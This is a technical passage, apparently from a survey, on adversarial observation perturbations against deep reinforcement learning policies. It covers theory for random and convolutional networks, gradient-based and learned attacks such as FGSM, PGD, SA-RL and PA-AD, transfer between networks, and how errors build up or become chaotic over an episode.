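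The formula also shows that noise is weaker than a gradient step by a factor of about √n in this nonlinear network, as it is in a linear policy. Suppose the perturbation δ is drawn independently of the weights and the slope of ψ is never steeper than 1. Hidden unit i then changes by at most |wᵢ · δ|, which is typically ‖δ‖/√n. The random signs aᵢ make these changes mostly cancel in the sum, so after division by √k the output changes by about ‖δ‖/√n or less. At Atari size, noise of length 1 therefore moves the output by at most about 0.006, while a gradient step of length 1 moves it by an amount comparable to the output itself. To change a typical decision, the noise would have to be roughly as long as the input.

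For the ReLU, Bubeck and colleagues also note that a step along Σ aᵢwᵢ works in place of the gradient step. This direction does not depend on the input, so it plays the part that the weight vector of the bad action plays in Korkmaz's linear proposition. About half of the hidden units are active for any given input, and from this one can calculate that the fixed direction makes an angle of about 45° with the gradient at a typical input. An adversary who can add only one fixed perturbation therefore needs it to be only about 1.4 times as long as one fitted to the input. (The sign of the step still depends on which decision the adversary wants to change.)

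### Width, depth and convolution

Mathematicians have proved that small adversarial perturbations exist for progressively broader classes of random networks. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this first for ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that moving the input along the gradient by a distance of about ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors, changes the sign of the output. Bubeck and colleagues allowed a single hidden layer wider than the input, though not exponentially wide, and Bartlett and colleagues allowed several layers with a wide range of widths. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width by proving that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, rather than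 in every direction around the input.

Depth still limits what carries over. In the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, the constant in front of ‖x‖/√n grows exponentially with the number of layers. They also prove that a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a large enough power of n computes an almost constant function, which leaves no decision for an adversarial perturbation to change. Montanari and Wu add that random functions become rougher with depth. If such a function still takes both signs often, nearby inputs with the opposite sign must exist, but a single gradient step is probably less likely to find them.

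These proofs require networks far larger than real ones. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, up to a factor for the failure probability, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. With one hidden layer, a largest width of 28,224 and C = 1, this comes to about 10²⁴² units. The theorem shows how the perturbation scales as networks grow, but it does not give a usable figure for a particular policy.

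Networks that play Atari games from pixels are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position on the screen. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth also have adversarial perturbations, but his proof does not show how to find them. His general bound on their length depends on the number of channels at each position, not on the total number of inputs, so it is weak for an Atari observation, which has only four channels (one per frame). Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the length to about ‖x‖/√n, where n is the total number of inputs, provided that most inputs are not close to zero. They showed that a single gradient step finds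 the perturbation with probability at least 95 per cent.

Their proof needs a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU, although they conjecture that similar ideas would cover it. It also requires that every layer have enough channels and that the number of channels not grow too much from one layer to the next. The standard DQN for Atari uses ReLUs and goes from 4 channels to 32 in its first layer, so the strongest theorem on convolutional networks does not apply to it even before training.

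### From random weights to trained policies

Training changes the weights, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of 2 to 8 layers to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled the MNIST images to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√n equals 1, and used gradient descent to search for adversarial perturbations of 1,000 images. For most images they found one a few units long, close to the scale the theorem gives for random weights. They did not measure how long random noise would have to be to change the classification.

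*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that, in the settings it covers, training a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs makes it vulnerable. A perturbation much shorter than √n can change the trained network's decision on every training example, even if a robust network that fits the same data exists. When one does exist, the vulnerability comes from the training method rather than the task. According to Montanari and Wu, the result holds for at most about √n training examples. That would be 168 at Atari size, whereas a DQN trains on millions of frames.

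A similar comparison is possible for simulated-robot policies, which have no decision boundary. Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of the policy's k action numbers with respect to its n inputs. A small perturbation η changes the action by about Jη. Per unit length of η, the change in the worst direction is the largest singular value of J. For a random direction, the average squared change per unit length squared is the sum of the squared entries of J divided by n (Daniely and Mehalel use a form of this identity in their proof). The worst direction therefore moves the action between √(n/k) and √n times as far as a typical random one. The ratio is lowest if the policy is equally sensitive in k directions and highest if it is sensitive in only one.

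Hopper has 11 inputs and 3 action dimensions, so its ratio must lie between 1.9 and 3.3. Ant has 111 inputs and 8 action dimensions, which gives a range of 3.7 to 10.5. These limits apply to any network, however it was trained, as long as the perturbation is small enough for the linear approximation to hold. They limit only the ratio between changes in the action, and the loss of return can differ between random and adversarial perturbations by a much larger or smaller factor.

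To repeat the classifier tests on game-playing policies, one would take many observations, find the shortest perturbation that changes the action in each, and compare its length with the distance to the boundary along random directions. Korkmaz's experiments instead compare how much return is lost under aimed and random perturbations of equal length. A much larger loss from the aimed perturbation shows that noise would have to be longer to do comparable damage, but not whether it would have to be 2 times or 168 times as long. Her results are therefore consistent both with nearly flat boundaries and with boundaries that curve enough to remove most of the √n advantage.

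## How a targeted perturbation of a single decision is found

An attack on an image classifier looks for a small change to the image that increases the network's error on the correct label. A policy's observations have no correct labels, and rewards measure how well an episode went without identifying the right action in a given frame. An attack on a policy therefore needs a substitute for the label to compute a harmful direction, and the published methods differ mainly in the substitute they choose.

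### The policy's own choice as the label

Huang and colleagues assume that the policy plays well and treat its preferred action a* as the correct one. Their loss is L(x) = −log π(a* | x), which rises as a* becomes less probable. The fast gradient sign method replaces L with its linear approximation around x and takes the perturbation in the box that raises this approximation the most:

η = ε sign(∇L(x)).

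If the perturbation's l2 norm is limited, the same reasoning gives a step along the gradient itself. If its l1 norm is limited, the reasoning gives a perturbation that changes only the inputs with the largest gradient entries.

A DQN needs an adjustment, because the probability of a* is exactly 1 and stays there under a tiny change, which makes the gradient zero for almost every input. Huang and colleagues therefore use a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q), but only to compute the perturbation. The gradient then works out to

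∇L = Σ π(a | x) (∇Q_a − ∇Q_a*), summed over the actions a other than a*.

Each term is the direction that raises one rival relative to a*, weighted by that rival's probability. With several rivals, these directions can partly cancel, so the step may not move the policy towards any of them. The method also fails if the gradient changes much within the budget.

### An example with four inputs

Consider a linear policy with two actions, A and B, whose weights are w_A = (0.5, −0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and w_B = (−0.3, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2). For the observation x = (0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1), A scores 0.23 and B scores 0.09, so the policy takes A with a margin of 0.14. A perturbation η changes this margin by ⟨w_A − w_B, η⟩, where w_A − w_B = (0.8, −0.6, 0.4, 0.2).

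The softmax gives B a probability of 0.465, so the gradient of the loss is −0.465 × (0.8, −0.6, 0.4, 0.2). Its signs are (−, +, −, −). With a budget of 0.1, the perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which lowers the margin by 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.2. The margin is now −0.06, so the policy takes B.

One gradient is enough here because the best change to each input depends only on the sign of its weight difference, which is the same at every observation.

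There are only 16 sign vectors with four entries, so we can check them all. At a budget of 0.1, the aligned vector changes the action, and so does the one that differs from it only in the fourth input, which has the smallest weight difference. Of the other 14, five lower the margin but not enough to change the action, two leave the margin unchanged, and seven raise it.

| Budget ε | Margin after the aligned step | Sign vectors that change the action |
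|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | −0.02 | 1 of 16 |
| 0.10 | −0.06 | 2 of 16 |
| 0.20 | −0.26 | 5 of 16 |
| 0.40 | −0.66 | 7 of 16 |

The share never exceeds 7 in 16, however large the budget, because the other nine vectors do not lower the margin. A random draw has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the aligned vector with four inputs, and a 1 in 2ⁿ chance with n inputs.

### Repeated gradient steps

In a deep network, the gradient at the clean observation may be a poor guide to the far side of the box. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a small step, recomputes the gradient, and repeats:

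x_(k+1) = clip(x_k + α sign(∇L(x_k))).

Here α is the step size, and "clip" moves any input number that is more than ε from its clean value back to the nearest edge of the box. A single step with α = ε is the fast gradient sign method. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for testing policies, mentions both methods in its discussion of attacks on reinforcement learning.

PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss and miss a perturbation elsewhere in the box that gives a higher loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) examined this risk for image classifiers by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers, so restarting the search gained little. These results do not rule out an isolated maximum that gradient steps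 seldom reach.

The perturbations were at angles close to 90° to one another, so a network can have a great many harmful directions around one input. Random points in the box still had a much lower loss than the maxima, and even than points midway between two of them. Both observations fit the argument for random directions, which allows for a very large number of harmful ones. Mądry and colleagues also found that the perturbations were less aligned with the gradient at the clean image as the budget grew, and that some had a negative inner product with it. A single gradient step is therefore least reliable at large budgets.

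### The shortest perturbation that changes the action

Instead of fixing the budget, one can look for the shortest perturbation that changes the decision. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, did this for classifiers by adding the squared length of the perturbation to a penalty for failing to change the label. Written for a DQN, with any change of action counting as success, the problem is to minimise

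‖δ‖² + c · max(Q_a*(x + δ) − max Q_a(x + δ), −κ),

where the inner maximum is over the actions other than a*. With κ = 0, the penalty is c times the margin and stops falling once the action changes. A positive κ asks for the new action to lead by that amount.

The search stays at the clean observation if c is too small, and crosses the boundary farther away than necessary if c is so large that the perturbation's length has almost no effect. Carlini and Wagner choose c by binary search. When comparing loss functions, they tried 20 values of c per image and took 10,000 gradient steps for each, whereas the fast gradient sign method needs one gradient.

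They compared seven penalties and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, which was cross-entropy. They attribute this to gradients that grow from about a millionth near the original image to about a half near the adversarial one, so that no single c suits the whole search. (The fast gradient sign method avoids this problem by discarding the gradient's size.)

*EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) adds a second penalty, β‖δ‖₁, to create an "elastic-net" attack. After each gradient step, the algorithm resets any input that has moved by β or less to its original value and moves every other input back toward its original value by β, so the final perturbation changes fewer inputs. Setting β = 0 gives Carlini and Wagner's method.

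In the four-input example, the shortest perturbation in the l2 norm that makes the two scores equal is (−0.093, 0.070, −0.047, −0.023), with a length of 0.128. The shortest in the l1 norm changes only the first input, by −0.175. Korkmaz uses both formulations to find directions for Atari policies.

Either search can get stuck in a local minimum. Carlini and Wagner run theirs from several random starting points, but the perturbation they find still gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. A perturbation that barely crosses the boundary will often produce the second-best action, which may be nearly as good as the best.

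### Why a changed action need not lower the return

Suppose a DQN's Q-values are accurate, and are 10, 9.9 and 2 for its three actions. Changing the first action to the second once lowers the expected return by 0.1, while changing it to the third lowers it by 8. Some changes don't affect the return. In Pong, for example, several of the six actions move the paddle in the same way. If the policy's preferred action was a mistake, pushing the policy towards another one may even raise the return.

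A change that lowers reward can also keep the policy away from a worse outcome. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid where one cell gives a reward of +1, another gives −1, and both end the episode. The best and worst routes pass through the same cell, and both move right from it. An attack has to plan ahead to achieve the lowest possible return, because one that always makes the preferred action less likely will sometimes divert the policy from the worst route at that cell.

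### Aiming at the action with the lowest value

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, use the policy's value estimates to choose a target. They minimise −log π(a_w | x) to raise the probability of the worst action, a_w, which has the lowest Q-value in the current state. The loss of Huang and colleagues lowers the probability of a* without specifying which other action should become more probable. The algorithm of Pattanaik and colleagues tries several step lengths along the gradient direction and keeps the one that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state.

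The method depends on accurate Q-values, which Pattanaik and colleagues assume. It can also use its perturbation budget without changing the decision, because a DQN always takes the top-scoring action, and making a_w more probable has no effect unless a_w or another action overtakes a*.

The same paper includes an attack without gradients, which draws several random perturbations and keeps the one that leads to the lowest-valued action. On cart-pole and mountain car, two simple control tasks with four and two inputs, it did more damage than the method of Huang and colleagues, though less than the gradient attack on a_w. (The printed procedure does not show how the budget limits the gradient step, so the attacks may have differed in size.)

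This selection step makes the perturbation adversarial, even though each candidate is random. In the four-input example, ten random sign vectors at a budget of 0.1 have a 74 per cent chance of including at least one that changes the action. But the approach scales badly with the number of inputs. With equal weights on 28,224 inputs, the best of a million random sign vectors typically achieves about 3 per cent of the margin reduction that the aligned sign vector does.

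When actions are continuous, there is no finite list from which to pick the worst. But many training methods for robots also produce a critic, a second network that estimates the Q-value of any action in any state. The gradient of Q(s, π(x)) with respect to the observation x can then guide a search for an observation that leads the policy to a low-valued action.

The true state s must stay fixed during this search, because the perturbation does not move the robot. Zhang and colleagues point out that Pattanaik and colleagues replaced s with the perturbed observation in their formula. The search can then lower the critic's estimate by making the state look bad, without making the action worse. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping s fixed made the attack more successful. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise holds the critic's observation fixed in one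 of its tests on HalfCheetah. It also tests a random direction and a gradient step towards a chosen action.

An inaccurate critic can't reliably identify a good direction for the perturbation, and PPO's critic usually learns only the value of a state, not of each action. For their robust Sarsa attack, Zhang and colleagues therefore train a new critic on the finished policy's behavior, with a penalty that keeps its estimates from changing sharply when the action changes slightly.

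### Moving the whole action distribution

Their maximal action difference attack needs neither a label nor a critic. It looks for the perturbation that changes the policy's action distribution the most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a Gaussian policy with mean μ(x) and a fixed covariance matrix Σ, this divergence is half of

D = (μ(x + η) − μ(x))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(x + η) − μ(x)).

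D is zero at the clean observation and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is zero and gives a gradient step no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to their gradient steps, which moves the search away from the clean observation. For a small perturbation η, the gradient of D is proportional to JᵀΣ⁻¹Jη, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the mean action. Repeated steps therefore amplify the part of the noise that lies along the policy's most sensitive directions.

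To the same approximation, η and −η give the same D, so the attack does not distinguish between them, although one may make a robot stumble and the other may steady it. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss of return is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance (the greatest difference in the probability of any set of actions) between the clean and perturbed policies. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible absolute reward, or about 19,800 times that reward for γ = 0.99. Since the loss cannot exceed 200 times that reward, the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 1 per cent. It guarantees that a tiny change in the action distribution does little harm, but because it is only an upper bound, a large change may also do little harm.

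Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, also attack the whole distribution. They argue that earlier methods miss much of a policy's vulnerability because they compute a gradient from one sampled action. That sample is random, and several quite different actions may be nearly optimal. In a continuous action space, the policy can also replace a lost action with a neighbouring one.

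Their method, distribution-aware projected gradient descent (DAPGD), maximises the Bhattacharyya distance

−ln ∫ √(π(a | x + η) π(a | x)) da,

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. It starts from the clean observation plus a small amount of Gaussian noise, then takes 50 or 100 sign-gradient steps and limits the total change to 0.1 per input. The random start matters here too, because the gradient of this distance is also zero at the clean observation.

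Their criticism does not apply to the maximal action difference attack, which already compares whole distributions. They did not list this attack among their seven baselines. If the policy's covariance does not depend on the observation, the Bhattacharyya distance is D/8 and the KL divergence is D/2. The two gradients then have the same signs, so the same starting point and step size give the same perturbation. Yet Duan and colleagues report lower rewards with the Bhattacharyya distance than with the KL divergence. Either their policies' covariance varied with the observation, or the difference came from something else, such as variation between runs. Their main result is a drop in reward 22.03 per cent larger than the best baseline's, which is the average of 18.67 per cent for undefended policies and 25.38 per cent for policies with extra training against PGD. Each of these two figures was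 measured over three simulated driving tasks. For the undefended policies, the advantage was about 45 per cent on one task and 5 to 7 per cent on the other two.

### Why perturbations transfer between networks

A perturbation computed for one network often works on another. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients at the same observation. If both networks are nearly linear over the step, a step along the first network's gradient changes the second network's loss by ρ times as much as a step of the same length along the second network's own gradient. A random direction in an Atari observation typically has a cosine of 0.006 with the gradient. The gradient of a substitute network with ρ = 0.1 would therefore be about 17 times as effective as typical noise, even though the two networks' gradients are 84° apart.

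A sign perturbation can also succeed when the substitute policy used to compute it has some wrong signs. Suppose a substitute for the four-input policy has the weight difference (0.6, −0.2, 0.5, −0.1). Its last entry has the wrong sign, but at a budget of 0.1 its perturbation still lowers the original policy's margin by 0.16, which is enough to change the action.

Networks that learn the same task may rely on similar features of the observation, which would align their gradients. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations transferred between Atari policies that differed only in their random starting weights, and less well between policies trained with different algorithms. When the perturbation's l1 norm was limited, however, transfer between algorithms was nearly as effective as a direct attack in most cases.

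A perturbation that only just crosses one network's boundary may fall short of another's. Carlini and Wagner increased κ to push perturbations further across, which let them transfer perturbations from an ordinary classifier to one trained with defensive distillation. Chen and colleagues did the same kind of transfer on handwritten digits and succeeded nearly 99 per cent of the time. If two networks rely on unrelated features, though, ρ may be no larger than for a random direction, in which case the transferred perturbation works no better than noise.

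## How perturbations add up over an episode

A perturbation of one observation can change one action. The later effects depend on how the environment turns that action into a new state and how the policy reacts to that state. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes this as closed-loop control. In open-loop control, a fixed sequence of actions runs regardless of the state.

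When a DQN plays a game without random events, noise that never changes its top-scoring action doesn't change the episode, because the game receives the same actions. In a robot policy with continuous actions, every perturbation, however small, shifts the action slightly. The robot then ends up in a slightly different position, so its next observation differs even without new noise. These differences may die out or build up, depending on how strongly the control loop corrects them.

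### A feedback loop with one number

Let x(t) be the distance of a robot joint from its proper position at step t, and suppose that

x(t+1) = a x(t) + w(t).

The factor a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the deviation that remains after the policy corrects for it, and w(t) is the new error that the perturbed observation causes by changing the action. An error w at one step shrinks to aw a step later, then to a²w, and so on.

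Suppose w(t) is independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. The variances of independent errors add, so the variance of x settles at s²(1 + a² + a⁴ + …), which gives it a standard deviation of s/√(1 − a²). If an adversary instead pushes by s in the same direction at every step, the errors themselves add, and x settles at s(1 + a + a² + …) = s/(1 − a).

| a | Independent noise | Persistent push | Ratio |
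|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15s | 2s | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.29s | 10s | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 7.09s | 100s | 14 |

The noise and the push have the same root-mean-square size at each step, and the loop has only one input, so high-dimensional geometry does not contribute to the difference in their effects. The push has a larger effect because its errors never cancel. This advantage is greatest when the loop corrects slowly, but it also takes longer to build up in that case. At a = 0.99, the push needs about 100 steps to reach 63 per cent of its final effect.

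With many inputs, the advantage of a persistent perturbation multiplies the advantage of an aimed one. Let w(t) = ⟨k, η(t)⟩, where k lists the sensitivity of the action to each of the n inputs. A perturbation along k produces an error about √n times as large as a typical random perturbation of the same length. With Hopper's 11 inputs and a = 0.9, a persistent perturbation along k therefore moves x about 3.3 × 4.4 ≈ 14 times as far as random noise of the same length drawn anew at each step.

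An aimed perturbation may not push in a consistent direction over an episode. The maximal action difference attack does not distinguish between η and −η, and if its sign varied at random from step to step, its errors would partly cancel, as noise does. Random errors can also persist. A miscalibrated sensor produces an error in the same direction at every step, though nobody chose that direction. Slowly drifting noise falls between independent noise and a constant error. If the correlation between errors k steps apart is 0.9ᵏ and a is also 0.9, the deviation settles at 7.1s, three times the level for independent noise. A test that draws fresh Gaussian noise at every step can therefore understate the harm from a faulty sensor.

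Control theory measures these average and worst-case effects with two norms. For a stable linear loop with a single input and output, the H2 norm is the root-mean-square output when the input is independent noise of variance 1. Here it is 1/√(1 − a²). The H-infinity norm is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the length of an input sequence, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. It equals the largest gain at any frequency, which here is 1/(1 − a), the gain for a constant push. A budget at each step limits the largest single disturbance rather than the length of the whole sequence. The worst case under such a budget is also 1/(1 − a) for this loop, but in other loops it can exceed the H-infinity norm.

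A push that alternates in sign can disturb the system more than a constant one. If a is −0.9, the policy overcorrects, and without a push x changes sign at every step. Under a constant push, x settles at about 0.53s, but under an alternating push its magnitude approaches 10s. The adversary therefore has to know which kind of loop it faces, and it can't learn this from the policy's gradient at one observation.

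### The adversary's own decision problem

In a game or a robot task, an adversary may have to do less damage now to do more later. Zhang and colleagues formalised this problem in 2020 with the state-adversarial Markov decision process. They add to the ordinary process, for each state s, a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may present in place of s. The adversary is a rule ν that picks an observation ν(s) from this set, and the policy then draws its action from π(· | ν(s)). In their analysis, they assume that ν depends only on the current state and does not change during the episode.

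For a fixed policy π, the value of a state under the strongest adversary satisfies

V(s) = min Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the minimum is over the observations ŝ in B(s), the second sum is over the next states s′, and R is the reward. V(s′) already includes the effect of every later attack, so the minimum takes the rest of the episode into account. Starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to the true values. In a small environment, this gives the exact worst case.

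Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with a three-state environment in which the adversary makes the normally optimal policy choose the wrong action in every state and earn nothing. A policy that acts at random is unaffected because it ignores its observations. They also prove that sometimes no memoryless policy is best in every state against its own strongest adversary.

A short argument explains why their bound on the lost value grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). Let R be the largest absolute reward and δ the largest total variation distance between the clean and perturbed action distributions. Run the clean and perturbed policies side by side from the same state, and match their random choices so that they take different actions at any one step with probability at most δ. By step t, counting from 0, they have parted with probability at most (t + 1)δ. After that, their rewards can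 differ by at most 2R per step. The discounted total is

2Rδ Σ (t + 1)γᵗ = 2Rδ/(1 − γ)²,

which is slightly larger than the published bound. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of steps at which the policies can part, and the other from the number of steps over which the loss continues. The published constant is 182 for γ = 0.9 and about 2 million for γ = 0.999.

This argument allows for no recovery after the first different action, so it is far too pessimistic for a loop that corrects its errors. The bound is also of little use for a policy that always takes its top-scoring action, because δ is then 0 if no allowed perturbation changes any action, and 1 otherwise. A robot that executes the mean action has the same problem, because two different fixed actions have a total variation distance of 1, however close they are.

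Finding the strongest adversary is itself a reinforcement learning problem, because a fixed policy and its environment together form a new environment for the adversary. The adversary's action is the observation ŝ that it presents, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. The next state follows the rule

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).

The second network that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2021 is a practical version of this adversary, and the attack is called SA-RL. The network takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the budget. PPO trains the network to increase the negated reward. Training may not find the best adversary, so Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe the attack.

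The 2021 paper also shows that some of the weakness does not come from neural networks, so making a network less sensitive to its input would not fix that part. In a small grid, an agent followed an exactly computed optimal policy stored as a table. The adversary could only report a neighbouring cell in place of the agent's true position, yet it repeatedly drove the agent into a trap. A policy with memory, computed for the same adversary, avoided nearly all of the damage.

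### Choosing an action before choosing the pixels

SA-RL's adversary outputs one number for each input dimension, 11 for Hopper and 28,224 for an Atari game. It learns by trial and error, but random perturbations of a large image almost never change an action, so its early attempts give it little to learn from. In Sun and colleagues' Atari tests, SA-RL harmed most of the policies barely more than random noise did.

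PA-AD divides the attack between a "director" and an "actor". The director is a network that learns by reinforcement which change in the policy's behaviour to target, and the actor computes a perturbation that produces it. Against a DQN, the director picks one of the game's actions, and the actor searches for the perturbation within the budget that gives this action the largest lead over the others. If the policy outputs probabilities, the director picks a direction in which to shift them, and the actor shifts them as far that way as possible. For a robot, the director picks a target action vector, and the actor brings the policy's action as close to it as possible.

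This division makes the learning problem much smaller. The director still receives the whole image, but against a DQN it chooses among at most 18 actions instead of setting 28,224 numbers. Sun and colleagues prove that the restriction does not weaken the strongest possible attack, because among the policies an adversary can produce within its budget, a worst one always lies at the outer limit of some direction of change. The proof assumes that the actor finds the best perturbation exactly, but gradient steps in a deep network only approximate it. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs the policy's weights.

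### Planning ahead and choosing when to attack

An attack that considers only the current decision is called myopic. The attack of Pattanaik and colleagues is less myopic because it uses Q-values, which include future reward, but these values assume that the policy will act normally from the next step on. Qiaoben and colleagues call this assumption pessimistic about the attack, since the attack actually continues. Their two-stage method assumes that it will continue. First, they train a "deceptive" policy in the same environment to earn as little reward as possible. Then they use projected gradient descent to perturb each observation so that the target's action probabilities resemble those of the deceptive policy.

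The deceptive Atari policies needed a million training steps, compared with 10 to 40 million for the targets. But the first stage ignores the perturbation budget. If small perturbations cannot make the target follow the deceptive policy closely, the target may reach states that the deceptive policy was not designed for. SA-RL and PA-AD avoid this mismatch because they learn from what the perturbed policy actually does.

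Other attacks perturb only a few steps. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) describes two from 2017 that still lowered the scores. Jernej Kos and Dawn Song perturbed the observation only when the policy's value estimate was above a threshold. Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues did so only when the best action was much better than the worst.

In the scalar loop, pushing at one step in ten would produce only a tenth of the average displacement caused by pushing at every step. Sparse attacks work in games because some steps matter much more than others, and an attacker, unlike random noise, can target those steps. In Pong, the paddle's position matters most just before the ball arrives, and the policy cannot undo a missed ball.

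Good timing does not guarantee the lowest reward either. In a second grid by Qiaoben and colleagues, the attack steers the policy away from its preferred move, but the route to the lowest reward requires a move that the policy makes neither on its own nor under this attack. The attack therefore cannot reach the lowest reward in this grid, however it is timed.

An adversary can also concentrate the perturbation on certain inputs. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simulated four-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting hazards. The robot made small detours but still arrived when the perturbation budget was spread evenly over all inputs. When the same budget was concentrated on the inputs that describe what was in front of the robot, it ran into hazards and failed to reach the goal. This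 demonstration covered a single task, so it does not show how large the effect usually is.

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that attacks such as SA-RL link successive perturbations too weakly. They train a transformer to generate each perturbation from the recent history over several time spans, guiding the training with an estimate of how much each perturbation lowers future reward. They report an improvement of about 3 per cent over existing attacks that learn from reward.

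In theory, the strongest adversary does not need this history if the policy is fixed and has no memory. The adversary then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the current state is enough to choose the best perturbation. In the scalar loop with positive a, for example, it can push x away from zero using only the current value of x. The push keeps the same direction because x stays on the side to which the adversary has pushed it. History may still make a good attack easier to learn, and it can matter if the policy has memory or the adversary cannot see the full state.

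### When tiny errors grow by themselves

If a is greater than 1 in the scalar loop, one tiny error eventually grows large without any further perturbation. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures this growth rate, and it applies to nonlinear systems too. Two runs that start a small distance δ apart are about δe^(λt) apart after t steps, as long as they remain close. In the scalar loop, λ is ln a. A system is chaotic if λ is positive but its state stays within a limited region, as a walking robot's does.

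Young and Pugeault measured these exponents in 2024 for policies from three training methods, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. They shifted the true state by 10⁻⁴ and followed the difference for 1,000 steps, rescaling it every ten steps to keep it small. On simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the SAC and TD3 policies had negative exponents, while the Dreamer V3 policies had slightly positive ones. On tasks with a two-legged walker and a running cheetah, policies from all three methods had positive exponents.

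Dreamer V3's Lyapunov exponent λ for walking was 0.16 per step, at which rate an error of 10⁻⁴ grows to 1 in about 57 steps. Making the initial error 100 times smaller adds only about 29 steps. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses 1/λ, called the Lyapunov time, as the horizon beyond which prediction becomes useless, which here is about six steps.

Near-orthogonality does little to limit this growth. The walker's state has 18 dimensions, so a random deviation typically has about a quarter of its length along any given direction, including the one that grows fastest. At an exponent of 0.16, that component lags only about nine steps behind a deviation of the same size aimed along the fastest-growing direction, so aiming a single perturbation gains only those few steps.

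A different trajectory does not necessarily earn less reward. Dreamer V3 scored 973 out of 1,000 for keeping the walker upright, even though its exponent was highest on this task. The robot can move in many different ways and still stay upright. But a high average reward can still include bad runs. When Young and Pugeault changed the torso angle of an SAC-controlled walker by 0.0005 degrees, the runs separated after about 50 steps and their total rewards varied considerably. They suggest that an adversary could repeatedly steer the robot onto the worst trajectories, but they did not test this.

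They also retrained Dreamer V3 with a penalty on the spread of the futures its internal model predicts, then compared the original and retrained policies with fresh Gaussian noise added to every observation.

| Task | Original exponent | Exponent with penalty | Reward under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | Improved |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.015 | 0.024 | Improved |
| Walker Stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | Similar |
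| Walker Walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | Improved |
| Walker Run | 0.135 | 0.111 | Improved |
| Cheetah Run | 0.034 | 0.028 | Similar |

The penalty helped in four of the six tasks, but changes in the exponent did not match where it helped. Walker Stand's exponent fell by far the most, yet the task showed no clear gain under noise, while Cartpole Swingup improved even though its exponent rose. An exponent measures how fast one tiny change to the true state grows. Observation noise acts at every step and can be large, so the exponent does not reliably predict the effect of that noise.

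Young and Pugeault (2026) reduced the exponents more directly in *GIFT*, by retraining a trained policy to follow the best of 128 of its own runs in every observed dimension. For SAC, the exponents on six walker and humanoid tasks became 8 to 56 times smaller, while the reported scores fell by at most about 3 per cent or rose. On humanoid walking, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.0034. At that rate, an error of 10⁻⁴ grows only about 30-fold in 1,000 steps.

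The paper claims a roughly tenfold reduction for PPO too, but its figures show reductions by factors of 1.3 to 3.2 on five tasks and an increase on the sixth. The PPO humanoids had also barely learned their tasks, with average scores below 90 out of 1,000, so their low exponents are not evidence of good control. A robot that has fallen over and lies still can also be very stable.

Young and Pugeault attribute the chaos to rewards that leave part of the state unconstrained. The reward for humanoid walking depends on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the policy isn't rewarded for returning the limbs to their earlier rhythm after a disturbance. A task that rewards holding one position does reward recovery from a disturbance. Consistent with this, *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) found that a trained pendulum policy brought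 every trajectory it analysed to the goal state. However, it could guarantee stability only for a small perturbation, because its bound grows exponentially with time.

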